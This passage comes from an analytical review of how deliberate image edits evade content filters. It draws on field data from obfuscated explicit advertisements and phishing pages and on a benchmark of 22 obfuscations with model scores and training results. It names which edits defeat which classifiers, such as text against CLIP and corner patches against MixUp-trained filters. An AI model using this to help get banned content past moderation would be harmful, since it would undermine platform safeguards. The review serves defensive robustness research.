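| Transparency, usually with a second picture | 46 | 1.0% | Contrast, loosely |

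The shares add up to more than 100% because one image can have several edits, and 816 images had at least three kinds of edit. Noise and blur make up half of the 5,897 entries, so ImageNet-C covers much of what these advertisers did, at least in name.

The counts also imply that at least 88 images had none of the seven edits. The 816 heavily edited images account for at least 2,448 entries, which leaves at most 3,449 for the other 3,537 images. A detector may have missed the unedited images, and some of the edited ones, through ordinary error.

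### How the detectors did

Yahoo's open-source model caught 39.7% of the 4,353 images, Baidu's service 35.5%, Google's about 30% and Clarifai's 28.5%. These rates understate how well the detectors handle obfuscated images in general, because the collection excludes any image that all four caught. Images that were hard for one detector tended to be hard for the others too, since 35.6% got past all four, compared with the roughly 19% expected if each detector had missed images independently.

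Nobody has the unedited originals of these advertisements, so we can't calculate an attack success rate, the share of flagged images that are no longer flagged after an edit. To isolate the effect of the edits, Yuan, Tang and colleagues applied five of the seven kinds to 250 ordinary pornographic images, at four settings each. All five could substantially weaken detection by Google's service and Yahoo's model. Stronger edits made detection much harder for some kinds but had little added effect for others. This is better evidence that the edits themselves cause failures, but the detectors date from 2018, and only newer audits can show how current services respond.

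### No sign of invisible perturbations

The same researchers inspected their collection for images that looked almost unaltered but had evaded all four detectors, and found none. To test their search program, they added nearly invisible perturbations to 200 images, computed to defeat Yahoo's model. Yahoo's model missed all 200, but the program caught 196, so it probably did not miss such images in the collection. An advertiser could still have hidden a computed perturbation beneath visible noise, where the eye would not detect it.

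Yuan, Tang and colleagues conclude that the advertisers probably used a fixed set of edits and did not compute gradients. They distinguish these images from the usual adversarial examples because the advertisers did not need to keep their changes faint, which is the same reason Gilmer and colleagues give.

There is also good evidence that the noise and blur were added deliberately. In the largest advertising campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were noisy, blurred, partly covered, semi-transparent, desaturated or otherwise varied versions of a single picture. Ordinary photography and compression would be unlikely to produce such a collection. The variety may also have served to make new posts harder for a platform to match with copies it had already removed.

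The frequencies in the table may not hold elsewhere. Chinese platforms remove explicit material more strictly than many others, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise it. A small check of popular posts on Twitter found only six such images among about 80,000. The search also could only find pictures with contact details and a recognisable person, so it would have missed images whose edits hid either one.

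### Phishing pages

Phishing pages are a second source of field evidence. A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords or other private data. Some security companies detect these pages by comparing screenshots of them with the real pages of known brands. If a page looks like PayPal's but isn't, the detector flags it. The phisher therefore needs a page that still convinces people it is real but that the detector fails to match to the brand.

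Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack deployed machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They also asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector. In a 2023 talk, they reported that the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 samples in July 2022, which experts had to review by hand. The great majority of these samples were unlike anything in the training data.

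The researchers examined 100 of the other pages and tried to infer how each had confused the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts:

| Inferred tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Restyled company name | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
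| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tactics. Blur and stretching have equivalents in ImageNet-C, but removing a company's name does not. A phisher also builds a new page and need not start from a fixed image, so the blurry logo is an edit only in comparison with the genuine one.

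These tactics are inferred, since nobody asked the phishers what they intended, and a blurry logo could result from careless copying. Yuan, Hao and colleagues had no access to the detector, so they could not check whether the apparent tactic had caused it to fail. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they "cannot prove it (yet)" when discussing whether real attackers compute gradients.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that treats a page as phishing if it strongly resembles a known brand, passes it as harmless if the resemblance is weak, and sends cases in between to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues' pages also came from near the decision boundary. A sample of such uncertain cases can leave out the most successful evasions, because the detector passes those pages as harmless without sending them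 for review.

Confusing the visual model does not necessarily defeat the whole system. According to PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, other components of the company's system identified the phishing sites. The PromptRiskDB entry is an unofficial copy of a record in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

Data from one company in one month can't establish how phishers behave in general, but a larger study partly supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* uses 451,000 real phishing sites and reports that some detectors with high accuracy on curated data do much worse on these sites. The evasion methods it lists include simple ones, such as leaving out the logo, and direct attacks on the detection pipeline. Simple tactics are common in real phishing, but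 phishers may also use others.

### Do people notice the changes?

A visible edit can make a phishing page less convincing to its intended victims. An advertiser whose viewers want the picture doesn't have this problem. To measure the effect, Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed 470 participants in the United States screenshots of 15 web pages each and asked them to rate how likely each page was to be legitimate. Half of the participants saw real pages mixed with ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw real pages mixed with altered phishing pages. Some of the altered pages were made in the laboratory, and others came from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected.

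| Type of phishing page | Share recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Evasive pages from the web | 63% |
| Laboratory pages with typos | 85% |
| Laboratory pages with a new background, extra images at the bottom or a visible password | 50–56% |

People caught the evasive pages from the web more often than ordinary phishing pages. The difference was statistically significant, but it may not come from the evasive edits. The evasive pages imitated only eight of the study's 15 brands, and some may have been badly made, since participants often mentioned wording or layout when they explained their answers.

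The laboratory pages allow a cleaner comparison between kinds of alteration, and only the typos made people significantly more suspicious. Few participants seem to have noticed the new backgrounds, which were mentioned in only about 4% of the 89 explanations analysed for those pages. But these alterations had fooled a detector that reads a page's code, so the result doesn't show that they would also fool an image classifier.

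The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than people are in everyday browsing. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants about the phishing. They found that some well-made evasive pages fooled most participants, including experts in information technology, while most participants easily recognised other evasive pages.

Both studies asked whether a page seemed genuine. An edited picture can fail that test and still preserve its content.

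### Five differences

The field studies suggest five ways in which deliberate edits tend to differ from corruptions.

| | Corruptions | Deliberate edits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | None | Make the filter fail while viewers still get the content |
| Choice | Depends on conditions, or on a benchmark's fixed list | People keep using what works |
| Strength | Depends on conditions, or on preset levels | As strong as viewers will tolerate |
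| Combination | Usually one at a time in benchmarks | Often several at once |
| Added material | Mostly natural effects such as snow or fog | Text, icons, codes or a second picture |

A deliberate edit has a purpose, so its position can depend on what the picture shows. An advertiser may cover only the area that a detector looks for, whereas ImageNet-C's programs apply the same operation regardless of what the object is or where it appears. Evaders may also want an image to fail in one program but work in another. Of the 1,430 QR codes that Yuan, Tang and colleagues found, 595 were unreadable to ZBar, an open-source scanner, but still worked in WeChat, the messaging app that potential customers used.

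The second difference, the choice of edit, determines which measure of accuracy is relevant. The advertisers seem to have picked from a fixed repertoire, so worst-case accuracy over a list of edits describes the threat they posed fairly well. A 2021 anti-phishing contest came closer to an adaptive attack, because entrants could query the detector repeatedly. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and that both relied only on their knowledge of the field.

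A real platform may give much less useful feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as several layers, the first of which is meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. The system's response is also delayed, which makes it harder to learn which edit worked. But the penalty for failure can be small. One advertisement in Yuan, Tang and colleagues' collection appeared 4,171 times, posted by 251 accounts, so losing one account would hardly have stopped its distribution.

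How strong a deliberate edit can be depends on what its viewers will tolerate, which the size of the change in pixels predicts poorly. In the 2024 study, typos were what made participants suspicious, even though a typo changes much less of the screen than a new background does.

Combinations are a problem for any benchmark that tests edits separately. Suppose a filter is right on 90% of images with noise and 90% of images with part of the picture covered. Its worst-case accuracy over the two separate edits must then be between 80% and 90%. But if an uploader applies both edits to the same image, those figures set no lower limit on accuracy, because covering part of the picture may remove the clue that survived the noise. Seven kinds of edit give 21 possible pairs and 35 sets of three, without counting differences in strength and order. Accidental damage also combines, as when a phone compresses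 a grainy night photograph, but those combinations follow from how people take and store pictures.

Added material raises a different problem because it can have its own meaning. If someone lays a picture of a boat over a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "boat" has identified something that is in the image. A benchmark with one correct label per image needs a rule for whether this counts as an error. But a filter that bans dogs should clearly still block the image, because the dog is still visible. The scoring of such edits should therefore depend on the aim of the task.

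### When the operation is the same

None of these differences is enough to distinguish an evasive edit from a corruption using the image alone. Blur, noise and colour changes appear both in ImageNet-C and among the advertisers' edits. Added material isn't a reliable sign either, since people caption photographs for ordinary reasons and some recent corruption benchmarks include stickers, watermarks or text.

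One way to tell a deliberate edit from an accident is to ask whether the person would have edited the image differently, or not at all, if the filter had worked differently. A shaking hand would have blurred the photograph anyway. Grain added for the look of old film may defeat a filter, but the person would probably have added it without one. An advertiser who copies a trick from other advertisers has made a deliberate edit, even without testing it on the platform's own filter, because the trick spread through its success against filters.

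The proportions of edits also matter when two sets share the same operations. Blur counts for slightly more than noise in ImageNet-C's average, but noise was about 2.6 times as common as blur in Yuan, Tang and colleagues' collection. A filter that handled blur well and noise badly would therefore do better on ImageNet-C than against these advertisers. Changing ImageNet-C's weights would correct for this mixture, but the advertisers could change their methods as soon as a filter improved on noise.

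An experiment can also have features of both categories. Yuan, Tang and colleagues took the idea of adding noise and blur to 250 pictures from deliberate evasion, but as in a corruption benchmark, they chose the settings in advance and did not adjust any image to the detector. Any static benchmark of evasion has to work this way, including the one Stimberg and colleagues built from 22 obfuscations.

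## Which benchmark imitates evasive edits, and how do models score on it?

Stimberg and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, Google Research and Google Ads Safety, designed their benchmark to imitate the edits people use to get banned images past a filter. They write that its 22 obfuscations are similar to edits they had seen in attempts to bypass Google's image policy classifiers. This is credible given where they work, but outsiders can't check how close the resemblance is because they don't publish those images or say how common each edit was.

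The advertisements that Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected in 2018 provide a partial check on the benchmark. Five of the seven kinds of edit in these advertisements have a fairly direct counterpart in it: covering part of the picture, rotation, colour changes, textures and a transparent second picture. The other two, noise and blur, appear only in modified forms. The benchmark shifts the colours of whole blocks or adds a border of random pixels, and it blurs only a background. Noise was the advertisers' most common edit. ImageNet-C tests plain noise and blur, but neither benchmark alone covers all the edits these advertisers used.

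### The 22 obfuscations

Stimberg and colleagues loosely sort the edits into five groups. Developers may train on 19 of the edits. The other three, called hold-out obfuscations, are only for testing.

| Group | Open for training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | Random colour shifts in blocks; halftone dots or lines; strips with inverted colours | Low-contrast triangles: contrast reduced by different amounts in areas bounded by triangles |
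| Transformations | Strips shifted in alternate directions; change of perspective; quarters of each block swapped around; rotation; swirl; wavy warp with a change of hue | None |
| Compositions | A shrunken copy on top of a blurred one; a low-contrast picture in a border of random pixels; a shrunken picture placed on another photograph | Perspective composition: the picture fitted into a scene, for example on a phone screen or behind a window |
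| Overlays | A grid of icons; a semi-transparent photograph; strips of another photograph; repeated text | Colour pattern: the picture turned grey and covered with a coloured pattern |
| Machine-learning-based | Computed patches in the corners; repainting in the style of a classical painting; repainting with a texture | None |

Ordinary image-editing software can produce most of these edits. The exceptions are the corner patches, which other researchers had computed earlier to mislead classifiers. The benchmark pastes in one of three such patches and does not compute a new one for the model under test.

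Each edit has settings, such as strip width or overlay transparency, which a program draws at random from a fixed range for each photograph. This makes it harder for a model to learn one exact pattern. When an edit adds another picture, that picture contains nothing from the 16 classes used for scoring, which avoids ambiguous cases such as a boat laid over a dog.

The three held-out edits follow a suggestion by Gilmer and colleagues to keep some families of transformations out of training. They still share some elements with the training edits. Perspective composition, for example, combines two of them, changing the perspective and placing the picture on another photograph. Stimberg and colleagues chose the three partly because they mix ideas from several groups and were among the hardest edits for several families of models.

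### How strong the edits are

Stimberg and colleagues tuned each edit against one classifier, aiming for settings strong enough to fool a filter but weak enough that people could still recognize the content. The classifier was the largest model in the Big Transfer (BiT) family. It is a very wide ResNet trained first on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, and then on standard ImageNet.

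The researchers tried a grid of settings for each edit and found the one that lowered the model's accuracy most. They then looked at 50 example images edited at that setting. If the broad class was unrecognizable in more than two of them, they moved to settings that lowered accuracy less, and repeated the check until the images passed. Finally, they set a range around the chosen values so that the edit would vary between images.

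The benchmark is therefore static, but its edits depend partly on one model, BiT. They are close to the strongest recognisable versions that a search against BiT could find, so BiT's score partly reflects that search, and other models are tested on edits chosen to defeat BiT. This tuning probably isn't the main reason for low scores, since older ResNets that played no part in it did even worse.

The visual check is limited evidence that the edits preserve content. It found two failures in 50 images, or 4%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Some images in the final set may also be more heavily altered than those checked, because the set uses a range of settings around the tested one. The researchers did the check themselves and don't report a study with independent participants, such as the 19 students who classified LAION-C's images. They also checked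 only whether a viewer could name the broad class. An advertiser, for example, needs a picture that viewers still find attractive, which is harder to achieve.

### From 1,000 classes to 16

The test uses ImageNet's validation photographs, cropped and resized to 224 by 224 pixels before editing. Stimberg and colleagues keep only the photographs from 207 of the 1,000 classes and merge those classes into 16 super-classes such as dog, bird, boat and clock. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so 10,350 remain. Applying the three held-out edits to each makes 31,050 test images.

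The models don't need retraining for the 16 groups. For each altered image, a model gives a probability $p(c \mid x)$ for each of the 1,000 original classes. The score for super-class $k$ is the average over the set $S_k$ of classes that belong to it:

$$P_k(x) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{c \in S_k} p(c \mid x).$$

The model's answer is the super-class with the highest average. Averaging instead of summing corrects for a bias towards super-classes that contain many ImageNet classes. In this scheme, ImageNet has 109 classes of dog but only one of airplane, so a model trained on it gets far more images of dogs and will favor them when its prediction is uncertain.

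Suppose a model is given an obfuscated photograph of a dog and returns these invented probabilities:

| Group | Classes | Total probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 109 | 54.5% | 0.5% |
| Bird | 49 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Airplane | 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Other 13 super-classes | 48 | 0.4% | At most 0.4% |
| Classes outside the 16 groups | 793 | 40.0% | Ignored |

Dog has the highest average, so the answer counts as correct. If the probability of airplane rose from 0.2% to 1%, the answer would become "airplane", even though the model's output would still make a dog more than 50 times as likely. A model that spreads small probabilities over many classes can therefore lose points on dogs and birds, and the usual measure of accuracy would not show this loss.

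Ignoring the other 793 classes makes the rule more lenient. A model could assign 90% probability to "jigsaw puzzle" and only a few per cent to dogs, and still be scored as correct as long as no other super-class had a higher average. A real filter usually blocks an image only when the probability is reasonably high, so it could miss a photograph that the benchmark counts as correctly classified.

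### Counting an image as correct

A model gets credit for a photograph only if it names the right super-class under all three held-out edits. The benchmark then averages the results within each super-class and gives the 16 super-classes equal weight. If $N_k$ is the number of photographs in super-class $k$, $H$ is the set of three hold-outs and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, the final score is

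$$A = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i = k}\ \prod_{t \in H} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}(t(x_i)) = k\big).$$

The product equals 1 if all three answers are right and 0 if any is wrong. This is worst-case accuracy over a list of edits, weighted by class.

Without the weights, a classifier that recognised every dog and nothing else would score almost 53%, and one that recognised only dogs and birds, without missing any, would score over 76%. When all classes have equal weight, they would score 6.25% and 12.5%.

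The drawback is that some photographs count much more than others. Airplane, cleaver and rotisserie each consist of a single ImageNet class with 50 test photographs. Together, these 150 photographs make up almost 19% of the score, and one airplane photograph counts as much as 109 dog photographs. If a model classifies about 62% of the photographs in every super-class correctly, the small super-classes alone give its score a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. A gap of one or two points between models may therefore be due to chance.

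### A worked example

The best model in the study by Stimberg and colleagues was ViT-B8, a vision transformer. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process them together, and the 8 is the patch width in pixels. The model's accuracy was 86.6% under the colour pattern, 89.3% under low-contrast triangles and 71.5% under perspective composition. Its worst-case accuracy was 61.9%.

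The three separate accuracies leave a wide range of possible results.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three accuracies | (86.6 + 89.3 + 71.5) / 3 | 82.5% |
| Highest possible worst case | The lowest of the three | 71.5% |
| Reported worst case | Counted image by image | 61.9% |
| Worst case if failures were independent | 0.866 × 0.893 × 0.715 | 55.3% |
| Lowest possible worst case | 100 − 13.4 − 10.7 − 28.5 | 47.4% |

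The value would be highest if every photograph the model misclassified under the other two edits was also misclassified under perspective composition, and lowest if no photograph was misclassified under more than one edit. The reported 61.9% is below the maximum but above the value expected if failures were independent, so photographs that ViT-B8 misclassified under one edit were more likely than average to be misclassified under another.

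Applying perspective composition to every picture would make ViT-B8 fail on 28.5% of them. Choosing the most effective of the three edits for each picture raises the failure rate to 38.1%. This adds 9.6 points, compared with the 24.1 points the other two edits would add if no two edits caused failures on the same picture. The mean error across the three edits is 17.5%, less than half the failure rate from choosing the best edit for each picture.

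Worst-case accuracy differs from an attack success rate because it includes photographs that the model misclassified before any edit. The difference is small for ViT-B8, which classified 99.1% of the unedited photographs correctly. If a correct label means that a filter flags the image, between 37.5% and 38.4% of the photographs flagged when unedited would get through under at least one edit.

### How 38 models scored

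Stimberg and colleagues tested 38 models that had not been trained on the obfuscations. The abstract's figure of 33 leaves out five versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. The other 33 had learned ImageNet's classes from labelled photographs. CLIP instead compares an image with written descriptions of each class, and the researchers used 80 curated prompts for these descriptions.

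The best model from each of the five collections had the following accuracies, in per cent.

| Model | Unedited | Colour pattern | Low-contrast triangles | Perspective composition | Mean of the three | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.0 | 62.8 | 22.6 | 38.4 | 41.3 | 8.4 |
| BiT-M ResNet-152x4 | 97.8 | 64.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 54.5 | 22.7 |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | 98.8 | 82.8 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 76.4 | 53.4 |
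| ViT-B8 | 99.1 | 86.6 | 89.3 | 71.5 | 82.5 | 61.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 70.6 | 82.2 | 76.5 | 55.5 |

The researchers tuned the edits against the model BiT-M ResNet-152x4. Like ResNet, ConvNeXt builds up its answer by scanning small regions of the image, but it is a newer design that borrows features from vision transformers.

Scores ranged from 3.7% for the old Inception V2 to 61.9% for ViT-B8. Every model except the CLIP versions classified at least 95.6% of unedited photographs correctly, so the low scores do not come from a general inability to tell the classes apart. However, Stimberg and colleagues find a clear positive correlation between worst-case accuracy and accuracy on the standard 1,000-class test. As with ImageNet-C's mCE, a better score can therefore partly reflect a generally better model.

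CLIP ViT-L14 is an exception. It had the lowest accuracy of all 38 models on unedited photographs but the second-highest worst-case accuracy. It was more accurate on photographs with patches in the corners (90.7%) than on unedited ones (88.0%). The researchers do not explain this. The averaging rule may be the reason, since it penalises a model that spreads its probabilities widely, but testing that would require the model's probabilities.

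### What larger models and more data changed

Within most families, larger models did better. Among the four ConvNeXt models trained only on standard ImageNet, scores rose from 23.5% for the smallest to 46.3% for the largest. Among vision transformers, smaller patches seem to have helped a lot. ViT-B32, ViT-B16 and ViT-B8 are about the same size but divide the image into 49, 196 and 784 patches. Their worst-case accuracies were 14.4%, 42.9% and 61.9%. ViT-L16, a much larger network with 16-pixel patches, reached only 50.6%. For these models, more computation per image improved robustness more than additional parameters did.

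Training first on ImageNet-21K helped some models and not others.

| Model | Worst case with ImageNet only | Worst case with ImageNet-21K first |
|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50x1 | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| BiT ResNet-152x4 | 8.9% | 22.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 42.2% | 40.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 46.3% | 47.2% |

Without the extra data, the largest BiT model scored barely higher than the smallest, but with it, the largest scored more than twice as high. ConvNeXt gained almost nothing, and its differences are small enough to be due to chance.

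Stimberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why ConvNeXt and vision transformers outperformed BiT and the older ResNets. The newer models first divide the image into patches, which earlier research had linked to robustness against norm-bounded attacks, and they were trained on ImageNet-21K. The training data can't explain the whole gap, because even without ImageNet-21K training, ConvNeXt-Large scored twice as high as the best BiT model. The patch explanation is plausible but untested. The model families also differ in their training methods, and the edits were tuned against a BiT model, so comparing the families' scores doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

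### The ranking depends on the edit

ViT-B8 has a final score of 61.9%, compared with 53.4% for ConvNeXt-XLarge. The two models are nearly tied on the 19 training obfuscations, averaging 88.0% and 88.1% respectively, though neither had trained on them. Most of ViT-B8's lead on the hold-outs comes from low-contrast triangles, where it is ahead by 13.1 points, so a benchmark with three different hold-outs could have ranked ConvNeXt-XLarge first.

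Some examples show how much the order changes.

| Edit | ConvNeXt-XLarge | ViT-B8 | CLIP ViT-L14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border of random pixels | 92.1% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| Picture placed on another photograph | 91.8% | 83.1% | 86.1% |
| Grid of icons | 74.6% | 88.2% | 76.2% |
| Repeated text | 94.4% | 96.2% | 65.7% |
| Perspective composition | 70.1% | 71.5% | 82.2% |

Among the five models in the earlier table, ViT-B8 has the highest accuracy on 10 edits, ConvNeXt-XLarge on another 10 and CLIP on 2. Stimberg and colleagues write that ConvNeXt-XLarge outperforms ViT-B8 on 8 of the 22 edits, but by their published accuracies it does so on 10. Either count supports their conclusion that different architectures are robust to different obfuscations.

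CLIP scores especially well on perspective composition. The researchers suggest that CLIP may have met similar pictures in its training data, since a photograph shown on a phone screen looks more natural than one under a coloured pattern. Li and colleagues later gave the same kind of explanation for high scores on ImageNet-C, but nobody has shown how much the exposure contributed in either case.

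Text had the opposite effect. It was the most damaging of the 22 edits for CLIP ViT-L14, and a smaller version, CLIP ResNet-50, recognised 7.2% of the pictures covered with text. CLIP may be more easily misled by written words than an ordinary classifier because it learned from images paired with text, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. An uploader who knew which of these models a filter used could choose text against CLIP or perspective composition against ViT-B8. The worst-case score doesn't reflect CLIP's weakness to text, because text is one of the training edits.

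Stimberg and colleagues tested whether their choice of three held-out edits was unusual by calculating the worst-case accuracy for all 1,540 ways to choose three edits from 22. For nearly all models, the official three were among the hardest sets. The exception was CLIP, for which perspective composition is one of the easier edits. CLIP's second place is therefore less impressive than it seems, because the headline score is a milder test for CLIP than for most models.

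Stimberg and colleagues published these results at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2023. There appear to be no published scores for newer models, so the 61.9% is a record only for one set of older classifiers and is weak evidence of how well a 2026 vision-language model could do.

### How high a score is possible?

A perfect score is probably out of reach because some images are unrecognisable after editing. If two in 50 were unrecognisable under each of the three hold-outs, between 4% and 12% of the photographs would fail because they were unrecognisable under at least one. A viewer who recognised everything else could score between 88% and 96%.

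In place of a human test, Stimberg and colleagues estimated a ceiling by combining models with the help of the correct answers:

- Using ViT-B8 for the colour pattern and the triangles, and CLIP ViT-L14 for perspective composition, gives a worst-case accuracy of 69.8%.
- Counting an answer as correct if either of these two models gets it right gives 80.4%.
- Doing the same with the best model from each of the five collections gives 86.9%.
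- Doing it with all 38 models gives 95.1%.

They regard the last figure as too extreme, since adding enough random models would bring the result close to 100%. A simple calculation supports them. If 38 models guessed independently and at random among the 16 classes for every altered image, at least one model, not necessarily the same one each time, would be right on each of the three edits for about 76% of photographs. The share would fall to about 2% with five models and below 1% with two. Luck therefore explains little of the 80.4%, and their conclusion that a single model could realistically exceed 80% is reasonable.

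The benchmark has no human scores on the same images, so it can rank models but can't show how far the best of them falls short of a person. One of the models may have recognised a boat from the surrounding water when the boat was hidden, and both may have failed on pictures that any person would find easy.

### What a fixed set of edits leaves out

To keep the benchmark static, Stimberg and colleagues excluded any edit that needs the model's predictions. The score therefore measures robustness to people who choose among three ready-made edits, but not to an adaptive attack. In practice, people have more than three ready-made edits to choose from. If an uploader could use any of the 22, ViT-B8's worst-case accuracy would be at most 61.9%, and probably lower.

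Like ImageNet-C's corruptions, the edits do not depend on what the photograph shows. A person can position an edit to suit the picture, then look at the result and try again if it hides too much. The resulting edit can therefore be more likely to fool the filter while preserving more of the content. Stimberg and colleagues mention edits that adapt to the image as a possible extension, for instance by treating pictures of people differently from pictures of objects.

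The benchmark is also limited because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a second correct answer counts as an error. This can't matter much for unedited photographs, since ViT-B8 gets 99.1% of them right. But if a dog is lying on a chair, an overlay might hide the dog more than the chair, leading the model to name the chair instead of the dog.

For someone who runs a filter, the lack of harmless images may matter more. Every photograph in the test belongs to one of the 16 super-classes, and models only have to identify which one. A filter has to detect whether an image contains banned content at all, and most uploads don't. A filter that blocked everything with a pattern, a border or repeated text could stop many obfuscated pictures, but it would also block posters, memes and screenshots. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't show whether a more robust filter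 would also be usable.

Finally, other researchers can't easily extend the test. Stimberg and colleagues released the altered images and the evaluation code, but withheld the programs that make the edits because these might help people get harmful content onto platforms. They also point out that ordinary software can make the same edits and that earlier researchers had bypassed cloud classifiers with simple transformations. These facts support publishing the benchmark, but they also suggest that withholding the editing programs gives only modest protection. It mainly keeps evaders from getting the tuned settings, which fit ImageNet pictures of one fixed size and would need adjusting for others.

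Researchers who want to apply the same edits to violent or explicit pictures, combine two edits or vary their strength have to rewrite the programs from short descriptions and repeat the tuning and the visual check. Because the released images are public, the three hold-outs stay out of training only if developers follow the rule, as with ImageNet-C.

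## Does robustness to corruptions or small perturbations carry over to deliberate edits?

A filter meant to resist obfuscations could be trained with methods developed for other image changes, such as augmentations that do well on ImageNet-C or adversarial training against norm-bounded perturbations. Stimberg and colleagues tried both, and also trained networks directly on obfuscations. In ResNets, little of the resulting robustness carried over to the three held-out obfuscations. A vision transformer gained much more from training on obfuscations.

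Most of the experiments use ResNet-50, with several training runs per condition. Two training set-ups were used, one processing 4,096 images per step and the other 512, with different optimisers and learning rates. Results can be compared fairly only within one set-up, because the choice of set-up had a large effect on accuracy. After training on ordinary photographs only, ResNet-50 classified 51.6% of pictures correctly under perspective composition in the large-batch set-up and 29.8% in the small-batch one.

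### Seven augmentation schemes

In the large-batch set-up, the researchers trained ResNet-50 without obfuscated images and varied only the augmentation. The table gives percentage accuracy on the hold-outs.

| Augmentation | Colour pattern | Low-contrast triangles | Perspective composition | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 10.2 | 54.6 | 2.0 |
| Random erasing (blanks out a rectangle) | 12.7 | 11.9 | 51.9 | 3.3 |
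| Colour changes | 11.5 | 12.0 | 52.7 | 3.4 |
| AutoAugment | 15.5 | 11.9 | 53.5 | 4.5 |
| AugMix | 12.7 | 21.1 | 52.1 | 4.6 |
| RandAugment (random standard alterations) | 14.1 | 13.7 | 50.7 | 5.0 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 11.0 | 14.2 | 60.9 | 5.1 |
| MixUp (blends two pictures) | 29.6 | 22.5 | 61.4 | 8.7 |

All seven augmentation schemes raised the worst-case score, but only CutMix and MixUp improved accuracy on every hold-out. Random guessing among 16 classes would score 6.25% on a single edit, so the network without augmentation was barely better than chance on two of the three.

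AugMix is the best test of whether success on ImageNet-C carries over. In experiments by Mintun and colleagues, it cut ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for AutoAugment. On the obfuscation hold-outs, AugMix and AutoAugment have almost the same worst-case score. AugMix's advantage therefore seems to mostly disappear there, though the comparison is rough because the two studies trained their networks differently.

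AugMix's main gain was on low-contrast triangles, where it doubled accuracy. It also beat every other scheme on the border of random pixels, one of the 19 training obfuscations, raising accuracy from 19.0% to 76.6%. Both edits reduce the picture's contrast, so AugMix may mainly help networks recognise faint pictures. AugMix did not help with perspective composition, which Stimberg and colleagues describe as very different from ImageNet-C's natural corruptions.

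MixUp's success has a fairly clear explanation for some edits. It trains the network on blends of two pictures,

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and it mixes the two labels in the same proportion. Laying a semi-transparent photograph over a picture is the same operation. MixUp raised accuracy under that edit from 56.0% to 88.3%, and under repeated text from 11.8% to 61.5%. CutMix was the best scheme for shrunken pictures placed on another photograph, which look somewhat like its own training images. This agrees with the finding behind ImageNet-C-bar that augmentation helps most with changes that resemble it. But MixUp also raised accuracy under colour shifts in blocks from 16.8% to 54.3%, where the resemblance is much weaker.

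The same training can also make a network more vulnerable to a particular edit. Without augmentation, the computed patches in the corners were one of the mildest edits, leaving accuracy at 68.3%. Every augmentation scheme lowered accuracy on them. The MixUp-trained network fell to 22.7%, about the same as on its hardest hold-out. MixUp is still the best of the seven against most of these edits, but someone trying to get past a MixUp-trained filter would have good reason to try the patches.

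### Adversarial training

Adversarial training lowered the worst-case score from 3.4% to 1.5% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, and from 7.4% to 4.6% for one that also trained on the 19 obfuscations. The method perturbed each training image in two gradient steps, changing no colour value by more than 4/255.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from perspective composition. For the network trained on ordinary photographs, accuracy under that edit fell from 51.6% to 34.5%, while accuracy under the other two held-out edits fell by less than two points. Results on the 19 training obfuscations were mixed, as these examples show.

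| Edit | Ordinary training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Wavy warp with a change of hue | 44.1% | 73.7% |
| Quarters of each block swapped around | 24.9% | 45.9% |
| Repeated text | 18.8% | 30.1% |
| Rotation | 59.4% | 32.0% |
| Change of perspective | 59.0% | 26.4% |
| Border of random pixels | 41.4% | 8.5% |
| Average of all 19 | 41.3% | 35.1% |

Stimberg and colleagues found that adversarial training significantly improved results on seven of the training obfuscations. But when the network also trained on obfuscated images, adversarial training lowered accuracy on all 22 obfuscations.

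The researchers find the harm understandable because their edits often change images drastically. This explains why resistance to tiny perturbations might not help, but not why it would make a network worse. They also tested only one perturbation limit, and a smaller one might do less harm.

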